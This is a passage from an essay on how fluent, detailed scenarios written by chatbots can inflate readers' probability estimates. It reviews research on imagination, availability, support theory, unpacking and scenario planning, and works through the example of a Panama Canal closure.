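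The researchers asked students to rate plausibility rather than probability because they feared the students would rate nearly all such odd combinations as very unlikely, leaving no room to detect a difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone's probabilities changed. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger rises in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). With 30 people, these figures are too imprecise to rank the causes, but they suggest that ease may not be the whole explanation. For someone who keeps returning to a chatbot for the same frightening story, the emotion may matter as much as the ease of imagining it.

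### When an event is hard to imagine

If an imagined event seems likely because it was easy to imagine, then struggling to imagine an event should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested this on 120 female students, who read about an invented disease said to be spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine (low energy, muscle aches and frequent severe headaches), and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). In each group, some students only read the description before rating how likely they were to catch the disease, while others also imagined a three-week period of having it before giving their rating.

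Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about those symptoms, while students who imagined the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to. These opposite effects are hard to explain if imagining works only by drawing attention to the event. They're also a problem for the broadest version of Koehler's account, since both groups who imagined symptoms had to treat the disease as real. Koehler could answer that the students given the difficult symptoms tried to do this but couldn't make sense of the disease.

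Petrova and Cialdini (2005), in *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, found the same pattern in advertising. Asking people to imagine using a product made them like it less if they were poor at forming mental images, or if the advertisement gave them little detail to picture. These three studies measured preferences, not probabilities, but they support the idea that the difficulty of imagining something itself affects people's judgments.

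In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated difficulty from content more directly by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because the last few examples were hard to find. The pattern reversed when the experimenters told people that background music affected recall, which gave them another explanation for the ease or difficulty. People seem to treat ease as evidence only when they think it reflects what they are judging.

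### When a model does the imagining

Someone who tries to work out how the Panama Canal could close may think of a drought, fail to see what would happen next, and conclude that a closure is unlikely. This inference is crude but somewhat useful, because likely events are usually easier to imagine than unlikely ones. When a language model supplies the missing steps, people lose this clue to how likely the event is.

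The effect could therefore be largest for strange and improbable events. Most people can already imagine a recession easily, so a scenario adds little, but few could work out on their own how a dispute over drinking water might close an international canal. Without a scenario, the difficulty of imagining the closure would lower their estimate of its probability. A scenario may make the closure easy to imagine, which would raise the estimate. The experiment on diseases suggests this, but it didn't test people who were given a finished story.

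Reading a scenario may have a weaker effect than imagining one. In the experiments on the disease and on cable television, the comparison group only read or heard a description. The results show that imagining adds something to a short description, but not that reading a long, detailed description has the same effect as imagining. A good narrative probably leads many readers to picture the events without being told to, but others will skim it. Users who direct the story, ask for a better motive and choose what happens next do more of the imagining themselves, so the older experiments probably apply better to them.

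Readers may also realise that the story came easily because of the model's skill, and they might then discount that ease, as people did when they could attribute the ease of recall to music. Keeping the model's skill in mind while reading would help, but a reader absorbed in the story may not do so.

### Imagining the past

The imagination effect concerns events that might still happen, whereas imagination inflation occurs when imagining a past event makes people more confident that it happened. Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman named it in *Imagination Inflation* (1996). They asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, the same people imagined some of the events they had rated as unlikely, then rated the whole list again. Of the people who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened,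 compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

Pezdek and Eddy objected in 2001 that much of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If someone rates an event 1 on a scale of 1 to 8, partly from haste or a misreading, a second rating can't be lower and may well be higher. An experimenter who selects events with low first ratings will therefore see the average rise even if nobody imagines anything. Pezdek and Eddy found that low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not people had imagined the events.

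Garry and colleagues replied that regression should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, so it can't explain why confidence rose more often for the imagined ones. This holds as long as the two sets of events start from similar ratings. But the objection shows that a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For the broken window, confidence rose in 24% of cases with imagining and 12% without it. A test of scenarios that selected readers with very low initial estimates would have the same problem, which is one reason to measure the belief shift against a comparison group.

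The effects of imagining past and future events may share some causes, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A person who imagines a childhood accident can later mistake the image for a memory, which can't happen with a future event such as a canal closure in 2029. Research on false memories after people see AI-made material, covered in a later section, is therefore only indirectly relevant to forecasts.

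### Does vividness matter in itself?

Taylor and Thompson reviewed the evidence in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found little support for the common assumption that vivid writing is more persuasive than dull writing. Most experiments that compared concrete with dry language, or text with and without pictures, found no difference in people's judgments. Stories about individual cases often had more influence than statistics, but they differ from statistics in more than vividness. Taylor and Thompson thought vividness might still matter when vivid and dull information compete for a person's attention, as they do outside the laboratory.

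Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed that vividness makes people think of more information related to the message, which makes the message more persuasive if that information is favourable and less persuasive if it is unfavourable. Their experiments supported this. So a vivid account of protests in Panama City might remind one reader of governments that gave in to protesters and another of governments that didn't.

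*Beyond the Obvious* reports four studies in which people who form strong mental images were often less influenced by vivid information than other people were. They tended to rely on less conspicuous information instead. They were more influenced only when the vivid information was all they had, which is roughly the position of someone who reads one scenario and nothing else.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more recent experiment with stories about the risks of AI, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories about deepfakes, biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, and then edited them. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and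 Australia, read one story each.

Every story raised concern, and those about individual victims raised it slightly more, by an estimated 0.06 (standard error 0.03). Readers also rated these stories as more vivid, and when the researchers accounted for vividness, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This does not establish that vividness caused the greater concern, because the researchers varied the type of victim and only measured vividness. Something else that goes with an individual victim, such as sympathy, could have produced both the higher vividness ratings and the greater concern.

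The study also measured concern, not probability. A reader may become more worried about a chemical attack because the story makes the suffering clearer, without thinking an attack any more likely. That could be reasonable, since concern should depend on how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is.

Ease of imagining also differs from vividness. The dated list of events in the canal example is hardly vivid, but it makes a closure easy to follow from start to finish. A vivid page about cracked mud and stranded ships could leave the reader with no idea how the drought led to that scene. The evidence that ease affects judgments of probability is better than the evidence that vividness does, so rewriting a scenario in drier prose may not reduce its effect much.

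### How memories become forecasts

Availability explains why easily imagined events seem likely, but it is little help in predicting which events a particular person will find easy to imagine. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) model this mathematically in *Imagining the Future*. In their model, people thinking about a new risk sometimes recall a statistic and sometimes recall experiences, including things they have learned from the media. The more similar an experience is to the risk, the more likely it is to come to mind and the more it helps people imagine the risk. Recalling one experience also makes people less likely to recall another.

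The estimate based on experience is a weighted average of σ, the chance that recalling an experience lets the person imagine the event. Each experience is weighted by S, its similarity to the event. A scenario could enter this calculation.

| What the reader remembers | Number of memories | Similarity of each (S) | Chance that it helps them imagine a closure (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship that blocked the Suez Canal | 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
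| News reports about droughts | 4 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Other news about shipping | 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| The chatbot's scenario | 1 | 0.9 | 80% |

The scenario raises the estimate from about 16% (0.38 divided by 2.4) to about 33% (1.10 divided by 3.3). If the reader also knows a statistic that puts the risk at 5%, and relies on it half the time, the average estimate rises from about 10% to 19%. The scenario also interferes with other memories, as Tversky and Kahneman expected, lowering the chance of recalling the Suez blockage from 25% to 18%.

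In this model, a new memory raises the estimate only if its σ is higher than the current estimate from experience. If a story comes to mind but doesn't help the reader picture a closure, it lowers the estimate because it takes the place of more useful memories. This resembles the result for the disease with difficult symptoms. The example assumes that people store an invented story alongside real experiences and use it in the same way, which they may not.

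Bordalo and colleagues developed the model to explain three surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020. On average, respondents thought 8.6% of those infected with COVID would die, while scientific estimates were about 0.68%. People hospitalized for another reason in the past year gave an average estimate of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. People who had experienced poverty, military service or other hardships less similar to the disease gave lower estimates, as the model predicts if such memories interfere with recalling more relevant ones. Older people, who have more memories of all kinds, were less pessimistic than the young, even about their own chances.

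Those surveys show correlations, and the researchers ran them before they had the model. They then designed an experiment on the risk of a major cyberattack, prompting some people to recall particular experiences before estimating it. Prompts raised estimates more when the experience seemed similar to a cyberattack, even if it had nothing to do with computers, and they reduced the influence of other experiences. Since the researchers decided who received which prompt, this is good evidence that what comes to mind changes people's estimates. The experiment doesn't show how often the change is a mistake, because a similar case can also be a good reason to revise an estimate.

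## When should a scenario change your estimate?

Readers can be right to raise their estimate after reading a scenario. They should think a closure of the canal more likely if the scenario describes a way it could happen that had never occurred to them, but not if they learned nothing and only found the story gripping. Many readers probably learn something and are also gripped by the story, so it helps to work out how much of a rise is justified.

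### Discovering an overlooked route

If the routes to a closure (R1, R2 and so on) exclude one another and together cover every way it could happen, the probability of a closure is the sum of the probabilities of closure by each route: P(closure) = P(R1) × P(closure given R1) + P(R2) × P(closure given R2), and so on.

Suppose a reader starts at 2% and doesn't know that the canal's locks run on fresh water. The reader learns this from the scenario and looks it up to confirm it. The reader then guesses that Panama has a 10% chance of a severe two-year drought before the end of 2029, and that such a drought would have a 15% chance of closing the canal to large ships for a month. Multiplying the two gives 1.5%.

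| Route to a closure | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| A ship sinks or runs aground | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| An earthquake or a fault damages the locks | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Anything else | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Drought | not considered | 1.5% |
| Total | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The total chance that the canal closes rises from 2% to 3.5%, an increase of 0.58 in log odds. If 10% and 15% are sensible guesses, the whole increase is justified, even though a chatbot's story prompted it.

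A reader who had already allowed for surprises should raise the estimate by less. If 0.3% of the "anything else" row covered causes the reader couldn't name, drought was one of them, and some of that 0.3% should move to the drought row. The total would then be between 3.2% and 3.5%.

The eight-event story is one version of the drought route. Even if a third of all drought closures went that way, which is generous, the story's probability would be 0.5%. New information can raise the probabilities of the story, a drought closure and a closure of any kind, but it can't change their order. A reader may learn a lot from the story, but if they then give it 5% and a closure of any kind 3.5%, they have broken the conjunction rule.

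### What the Istanbul forecasters could have learned

In Istanbul, one group of forecasters estimated the probability of a diplomatic break, and another estimated the probability of both an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break. The second group gave the higher estimate. Nick, a commenter on an essay by Yudkowsky at the blog Overcoming Bias, argued that such answers could be rational. If an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break, and nobody thought of it until someone mentioned it, then the second group had information that the first lacked. In that case, the forecasters would be guilty of "a massive failure of imagination", but not of a fallacy.

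A scenario can help by supplying a route to an outcome that is hard to think of but easy to check. Another commenter gave a purer example, in which one group of people must say whether a 180-digit number has a factor that begins with the digit 2. They can only guess, because finding the factors would take a computer years. A second group is told that the number is divisible by a particular 90-digit number, which begins with 2. They can check the division in seconds and then be nearly certain of this more specific statement, while the first group remains unsure of the more general one.

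A third commenter objected that anyone who has done the division must also be nearly certain of the general statement. That is correct. The conjunction rule applies to one person's judgments given one set of information, not to comparisons between people who know different things.

Nick's defence depends on whether the question reminded forecasters of something they had overlooked. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and newspapers had discussed a Soviet invasion since 1980, so professional forecasters surely knew of the danger. But they may not have thought of it while answering a one-line question about diplomatic relations. The experimenters could have settled this by mentioning Poland as one possible cause to a third group, then asking that group about a break for any reason. If Nick is right, the group's answer should have been at least 0.47%, the figure for the invasion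 and the break together. An answer near 0.14% would have meant that the reminder explained very little. The defence doesn't help with the Linda problem, where the same people judged both statements.

Yudkowsky advises the forecasters to be wary of the word "and" and to cut the probability of the combination by a factor of at least four. He also suggests that they think of reasons for a break, since the question is whether relations end for any reason. If Nick is right, thinking of reasons would have helped, but the cut would have made a reasonable estimate too low.

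### A story that the model would have written anyway

People may also treat the story itself as evidence. They may reason that if an intelligent system can explain so convincingly how the canal would close, a closure is perhaps fairly likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows when this inference works. It multiplies the odds of the event by the ratio of two chances, the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't going to happen.

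The user asked for a story about a closure. A model that writes fluently on any premise will write one whether or not the canal is going to close. The story is therefore equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to a reader who starts at 2%.

| What the reader observes | Chance of this if the canal will close | Chance of this if it won't | New estimate |
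|---|---|---|---|
| A model that can make anything convincing writes a convincing story | 99% | 99% | 2.0% |
| A model that is slightly better at true futures writes a convincing story | 95% | 90% | 2.1% |
| That same model tries and can't produce a convincing story | 5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| A canal engineer warns of a closure without being asked | 25% | 5% | 9.3% |

Models are trained on a lot of text about the real world, so they may well find it slightly easier to write convincing scenarios about likely events. But a convincing scenario is weak evidence that an event is likely if the model was almost certain to produce one anyway. An engineer's warning is better evidence of a problem because engineers seldom give one when nothing is wrong. A model's failure to write a convincing scenario would also be more informative than a success, because such failures are rare.

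Detail can be good evidence when it comes from a human witness. A time and a place make an accusation easier to check, so a liar has reason to stay vague, and a detailed accusation deserves somewhat more trust than a vague one. One commenter at Overcoming Bias suggested that people's sense of what is true developed for catching liars rather than for predicting events. A language model doesn't risk being caught in a lie when it adds a date to a story about 2029, so readers who trust its detailed scenarios may be misapplying a rule that works well with people.

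The facts in a story can justify changing an estimate, provided that the reader checks them. The canal's locks use fresh water from a lake, and a drought in 2023 forced the canal authority to cut the number of daily crossings. Both facts are true however the model came to include them. Yudkowsky recommends asking how anyone knows each detail, because support for one claim in a story isn't support for the others. The facts about the lake make it more believable that low water could restrict shipping, but they don't support the claim that there will be protests in February 2029.

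True facts can still mislead if the model chose them to suit the request. The Panama Canal stayed open throughout the drought that began in 2023, which suggests that the canal authority can manage a severe water shortage by admitting fewer ships. A model asked to explain a closure is unlikely to mention this. You can find a few true facts to support almost any scenario, so a reader who sees five of them should ask how many facts make the scenario less likely.

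A reader can test a scenario by asking the model for the opposite story, ideally in a new conversation so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. For example, the reader might ask how the canal could stay open to large ships until the end of 2029 despite a severe drought. If that story is just as convincing, the first one was probably persuasive mostly because of the model's skill. The reader should then return to the original estimate and change it only for facts that prove to be true.

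Equally convincing stories for and against an event cancel out, so a reader who started at 2% should stay at 2% rather than move to 50%. The reader also shouldn't favour a story because it is more exciting. A story about three years of adequate rain and routine maintenance is dull, but it describes what will most likely happen. It is better to compare the checkable facts in each story and the assumptions each one needs.

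### Support theory and unpacking

Someone who asks a chatbot for every way the canal could close gets a list instead of a single story. Psychologists call this "unpacking", which means replacing a general description with the specific ways it could come true. Unlike the details of a story, the items on a list are alternatives, so adding one can raise the true probability that at least one of them happens but can't lower it.

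If a list ends with "or anything else", it covers the same futures as the general description, so it should get the same probability. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why it often gets a higher one. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description's support, s, is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A)+s(B)).

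Suppose the support for "the canal closes" is 1 and the support for "the canal stays open" is 9. The judged probability of a closure is then 1/10, or 10%. If the first description is changed to "the canal closes because of an accident, an earthquake, a drought or anything else", and the four causes have support of 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, the total support for a closure is 3.0 and its judged probability rises to 3/12, or 25%. Listing ways the canal could stay open has the reverse effect. If that raises the support for staying open from 9 to 17, the judged probability of a closure drops to 3/20, or 15%.

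*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky that shows the effect with a very short list. People read about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, although the two descriptions cover the same outcomes.

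Support theory gives two reasons for such a rise. The list may remind people of something they had forgotten, such as a hung jury, or it may make something they already had in mind more prominent. A scenario that reminds readers of a possibility can justify a higher estimate, as it did for the reader who hadn't thought of drought. If it only makes a familiar possibility more prominent, readers have learned nothing new that would justify raising their estimate.

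People might also take the list as a hint, reasoning that the experimenter mentioned an item because it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of their telephone number. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, yet the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. So people can overestimate whatever possibility they are considering, even when they know it was chosen at random. The same could happen to someone who knows that the model wrote about a closure only because they asked.

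The formula also shows how people's probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Take three futures that exclude one another and cover everything, each with a support of 4. Someone who judges one of them against the other two listed separately gives it a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If "any other outcome" replaces those two, its support may be only 5, and the answer becomes 4/9, or 44%. If all three futures are judged this way, the answers add up to 133%. Judgments about two possibilities don't reveal this problem, because the formula makes them add up to 100% however inflated one of them is. Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

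### When a list lowers the estimate

Listing more examples of an event doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing atypical ones lowered estimates. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease", as Hadjichristidis and colleagues recount. Support theory in its original form can't explain this, because under that theory adding an example should never reduce support.

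Sloman and colleagues propose that people read descriptions narrowly. "A disease" makes them think of typical fatal diseases such as cancer, which have strong support. A list that includes cirrhosis makes them think of cirrhosis instead of cancer, even if it adds "or any other disease". An unusual example with strong support should therefore raise the estimate, and they found that it did. If a chatbot answers a question about canal closures with far-fetched causes, such as a meteorite or a mutiny, the user may think a closure less likely than before.

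In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that listing particular cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of those cases anyway. They argue that the longer description was harder to process, and that people took this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. This agrees with the evidence that events seem less likely when they are hard to imagine. It also suggests that a clumsy list of familiar causes could lower people's estimates, whereas a smooth story about an unfamiliar cause could raise them.

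The variety of the examples matters too. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. Some saw the examples Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, and others saw Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Both lists ended with "or some other European city", and the researchers had matched the cities for how typical they were and how much support they had. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, diverse examples led to higher estimates overall. In the first experiment, a pilot with 86 people, the average estimate without examples fell between the averages for similar and diverse examples.

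They suspected that diverse examples bring more of the category to mind. Five versions of a drought story may keep a reader thinking about drought, while stories about a drought, a shipwreck and an earthquake may also bring to mind a strike or a war. The varied set will probably raise the estimate more, but it also contains more information about how the canal could close, so a larger rise isn't by itself a sign of greater distortion.

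### Experts who considered too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect of scenarios on experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Consultants recommend such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary at Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible futures added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they rated every future as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

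Support theory predicts this when people unpack each possibility in turn and judge it against a vague set of alternatives. Tetlock describes the experts moving from the general idea of Canada's disintegration to particular stories in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. He writes that as the images became more vivid, it became more "taxing" to keep the other possibilities in focus.

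Tetlock found that experts who draw on many ideas, whom he calls foxes, usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* adds that hedgehogs did even worse in their own fields than in others. But the scenario exercises most affected foxes working on their own specialty, while hedgehogs' contempt for odd hypotheticals protected them. Foxes who know a country well can probably fill in the details of almost any future for it, and they are willing to take the result seriously. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a persuasive scenario, and it may make a reader more vulnerable.

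The exercises also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This finding is weaker than the one about totals, since it covers only two countries and an exercise that makes dramatic change seem more likely will reduce accuracy wherever little changes. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have made the forecasts more accurate. But a total of 158% is wrong whatever happened to Canada, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than 100%.

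Rescaling inflated probabilities to total 100% doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Suppose an expert gives three futures 70%, 20% and 10%, then raises them to 80%, 45% and 33% after the scenario exercise. The most likely future has less room to rise than the other two. The new figures total 158%, and dividing each by 1.58 gives about 51%, 28% and 21%, which leaves the two less likely futures with much higher probabilities than in the original forecast. If the most likely future comes true, the Brier scores for the three futures add up to 0.14 for the original forecast, 0.35 after the exercise and 0.37 after rescaling, where lower is better. The expert would do better to return to the original figures and ask what new information justifies each change.

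A chatbot user can run the same check. Before asking for stories, they could write down a few futures that exclude one another and cover every possibility, with probabilities that add up to 100%. If they then raised one probability after reading about a closure, they would have to decide which others to lower.

### Multiplying too many steps

Readers who have learned to distrust detailed stories can overcorrect and commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky thinks Nate Silver did this when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination.

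The size of the error depends on how strongly success at one stage predicts success at the next. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would have a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as Silver said. Multiplying 50% across six stages gives 1.6%, but the correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that he was strong.

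Once the candidate has passed four stages, the probability that he is a strong one is 86%, up from 20%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%. That is close to the prediction markets' 74%, but the example's numbers are invented and the result depends on them. The example shows only that a forecaster can be right about the first stage and still misjudge the chance of passing all six by a factor of seven.

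Knowing this doesn't make the correction easy. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people revise their beliefs much less after imagining a surprising success than after seeing one. He also notes that the markets' 74% implies chances of roughly 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that the argument may be especially persuasive to people who know about the conjunction fallacy, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. It also notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.

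In terms of support theory, a long list of stages unpacks failure and leaves success as a single item, because each stage is one more way to fail. Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, and Kaufman mentions in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that Yudkowsky had called an improved version of it an unpacking trick. Kaufman concedes that his first version had this fault, because its many separate entries for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. He later cut them back.

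Kaufman still defends the method. He wasn't looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and says that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure its rates on thousands of visitors, while nobody can measure the chance that Panama's government gives in to protesters in 2029, so the comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. In a comment that accompanies Yudkowsky's essay, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalls that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

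Giving each of the eight steps in the canal story a 50% chance puts the whole story at 0.4%. That is a fair reason to doubt that events will follow the story, but not to lower a 3.5% estimate for a closure, because most of that 3.5% comes from other ways the canal could close.

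## What happens when planners, forecasters and markets rely on scenarios?

Professional scenario planners can avoid both inflated probabilities and long multiplications by leaving the probabilities out. Herman Kahn brought scenarios into strategic planning in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation, where he used them to think through nuclear war. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that he and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. By that standard, the most useful line in the canal story may be the one where Panama's government has to choose between households and ships. A shipping company can think about that choice whether or not it expects the protests.

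Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the early 1970s, wanted to change how managers saw their business. He separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. His standard example of the first was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream nearly certain within days. Shell's stories ranged from oil producers restricting supply to growth continuing without a crisis. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that the stories dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, not with the war that led to the 1973 embargo. Shell's managers had prepared for the outcome, but none of their stories described how it actually came about.

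### Four boxes of the same size

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, James Derbyshire and colleagues describe today's standard method of scenario planning. Planners choose an issue, list the forces that affect it and link those forces into diagrams of cause and effect. For each diagram, they identify the two most extreme plausible results. They then pick the two diagrams whose results are most uncertain and matter most, combine those results in a table with four boxes, and write a story for each box.

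A shipping company might write a scenario for each combination of drought or no drought and a new reservoir or none. The planners would leave out the percentages below, which are invented and calculated as if the two events were independent.

| | Reservoir ready by 2029 (10%) | Reservoir not ready (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe drought (10%) | 1% | 9% |
| No severe drought (90%) | 9% | 81% |

The stories in the four boxes are all about the same length, although one of these futures is 81 times as likely as another. That does no harm if the company only wants to know whether it could cope with each of them. But a reader who wants to know what will probably happen can't tell from the layout, and may assume that all four futures are equally likely.

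Planners judge a set of scenarios by whether it prepared people for what happened, which is a different test from calibration. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran their program on conflicts among six countries, starting from the situation in January 2021. The scenarios included wars between 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries, and these covered all three wars that broke out among the six by January 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew about the wars when they built the model, which may have influenced their choices. Someone reading the scenarios in 2021 would also have had no way to tell which three of the five wars to expect.

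### Do scenarios cure overconfidence?

The best argument for scenarios as an aid to judgment is that people are usually too sure of themselves. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some unknown number, the ranges often contain it only about half the time. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked participants to estimate a future value and give a 90% range around it, both before and after a simulated planning exercise. He found that scenarios could widen their ranges.

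Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People tend to ignore extreme futures, and a detailed story offsets this by making such a future seem more likely than it should, as in the conjunction fallacy. If he is right, it would be hard to get the benefits of scenarios without the distortions.

Suppose a planner is 90% sure that between 11,000 and 13,000 ships will cross the canal in 2028. After working through scenarios of a drought and a trade boom, the planner widens this range to between 8,000 and 14,000. The wider range is probably an improvement if the planner's earlier ranges contained the true number only half the time, but if they already contained it 90% of the time, the planner has become less well calibrated. We also can't work out how likely a closure is, which was the chatbot user's question, from the width of the range.

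Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked for the same kind of range but also asked people how confident they were in their forecasts. The two measures gave different results. People who read scenarios became more confident, even when the scenarios contradicted one another, so a wider range doesn't prove that someone feels less sure. Perhaps a person who has read about both a drought and a boom feels well informed about the canal and trusts the forecast for that reason.

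Dilek Önkal, Paul Goodwin and their colleagues have studied how scenarios affect forecasts of product demand. In one experiment, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave people past sales and a statistical model's forecasts, together with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal later reported that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can make both demand forecasts and production decisions worse. This may be because the scenarios drew attention away from the sales figures, which were the better guide.

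This doesn't refute Schoemaker. When next month will resemble previous months, a statistical model is a good guide and scenarios can only distract from it. Planners use scenarios for changes that can't be predicted from past sales, and there may be no good model for those. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed. Tetlock's exercises with experts on Canada are evidence against it, since they left the experts with probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

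### "Probable" and "plausible"

Planners ask what is plausible because they think the word stops people from limiting themselves to what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 people with university degrees. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes of coronavirus deaths in England and of British house prices, along with the August 2021 figure for each. They then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year later. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" values and a third "surprising" ones. The table shows the average distance between the high and the low value.

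| Wording | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat extreme but still "probable" outcomes much the same as extreme but still "plausible" ones. Participants also gave the two words similar meanings in a questionnaire afterwards. Their conclusion is a little too strong for house prices, where the "plausible" ranges were about a fifth wider overall, a statistically significant difference. For deaths, a few enormous answers dominate some of the averages, and a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

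Asking for "surprising" values had a much larger effect, so a planner who wants people to consider extremes should probably ask for surprises. For a chatbot, the similarity between "plausible" and "probable" matters more. When a model calls its canal story plausible, the word may indicate only that nothing rules the story out, while the user takes it to mean something closer to "probable". The experiment doesn't show how high a probability the user would infer, because participants estimated prices and numbers of deaths rather than probabilities.

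The researchers had also expected the complex diagrams to lead people to give wider ranges, since a result that depends on more causes is harder to predict. They found no such effect.

### Reading a forecast as a scenario

Language models can now help with most of the standard method, from listing the forces to writing the four stories. A planner still has to check that each story is consistent. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil embargo that stays in force after the cartel behind it has split up. Such a contradiction is easy to miss when each paragraph makes sense on its own.

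The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to treat forecasts of AI progress as "scenario-structuring tools" and not as dates to plan around. It points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models largely drafted the report, and researchers directed and checked it.

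Planners have good reasons to distrust precise dates for general AI. Hardly any forecasts about it have come due, so nobody can check the forecasters' calibration. The wording of a survey question can move experts' answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance gives an official little idea whether a given policy would change that chance.

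This advice works for deciding which futures to think about, but deciding whether to spend money preparing for one requires a probability. Suppose a shipping company can pay $2 million to reserve space on another route, which would save it $50 million if the canal closed. If the company cares only about average cost, the reservation is worth buying when the chance of a closure is above 4%. A vivid story could easily raise a manager's estimate from 3.5% to 5% and change the decision, even if the story was called a planning tool.

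### *AI 2027*

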